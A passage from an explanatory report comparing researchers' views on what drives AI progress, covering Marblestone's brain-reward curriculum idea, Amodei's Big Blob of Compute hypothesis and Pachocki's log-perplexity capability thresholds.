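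The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks AI researchers have paid too much attention to architectures and learning rules and too little to what the brain learns to optimise. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given the brain many separate reward signals, some of which become active only at certain ages and together act as a curriculum. These rewards could fit into the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections, so his idea is compatible with Byrnes's.

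Marblestone thinks engineers would need to rediscover the useful part of evolution's work, but that this part might be short. Results from reinforcement learning offer some support, because changing what a model was rewarded for produced large gains with hardly any change to the base model. But people write those rewards for particular skills, such as solving a programming problem. Nobody has shown that brain-like rewards would work better, and the progress made in 2026 did not depend on them.

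### Researchers who expect current methods to be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has held since 2017 that only a few things matter much to AI progress: computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and enough numerical stability. He called this the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that reinforcement learning was following the same pattern as pretraining, and gave about a 90% chance of systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

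Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's learning. He isn't troubled that a model needs far more data than a child, because the model starts from random weights while the child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. He places what a trained model picks up while working on a task somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. These comparisons answer the complaint about data, but not Patel's objection that trained models still need much more help than people to master a new profession.

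His list also leaves more room for researchers' insight than its name suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports his 2025 guess that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about fourfold each year. His colleagues Kaplan and McCandlish now say that such improvements matter so much that the size of a training run is a poor guide to ability. Amodei could reply that these improvements just make the same few ingredients more effective. But if the ingredients include whatever researchers discover about data, objectives and stability, the hypothesis becomes hard to test.

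Pachocki puts even more weight on a single ingredient, learning to predict text. He believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text well. He compares training with compression, not with evolution or childhood, because a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. According to the summary of his account in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and further transformative abilities should appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

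He and Amodei both lead companies that have invested heavily in these methods, and they know more than outsiders about how well the methods work. But Sutskever's company depends on there being something new to find.

Pachocki matched most of his loss levels to abilities after the models had them. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because Pachocki named it before any published model had reached it. However, "further transformative capabilities" is vague enough to fit many outcomes. If loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate, OpenAI's released models will reach 0.70 in about April 2027.
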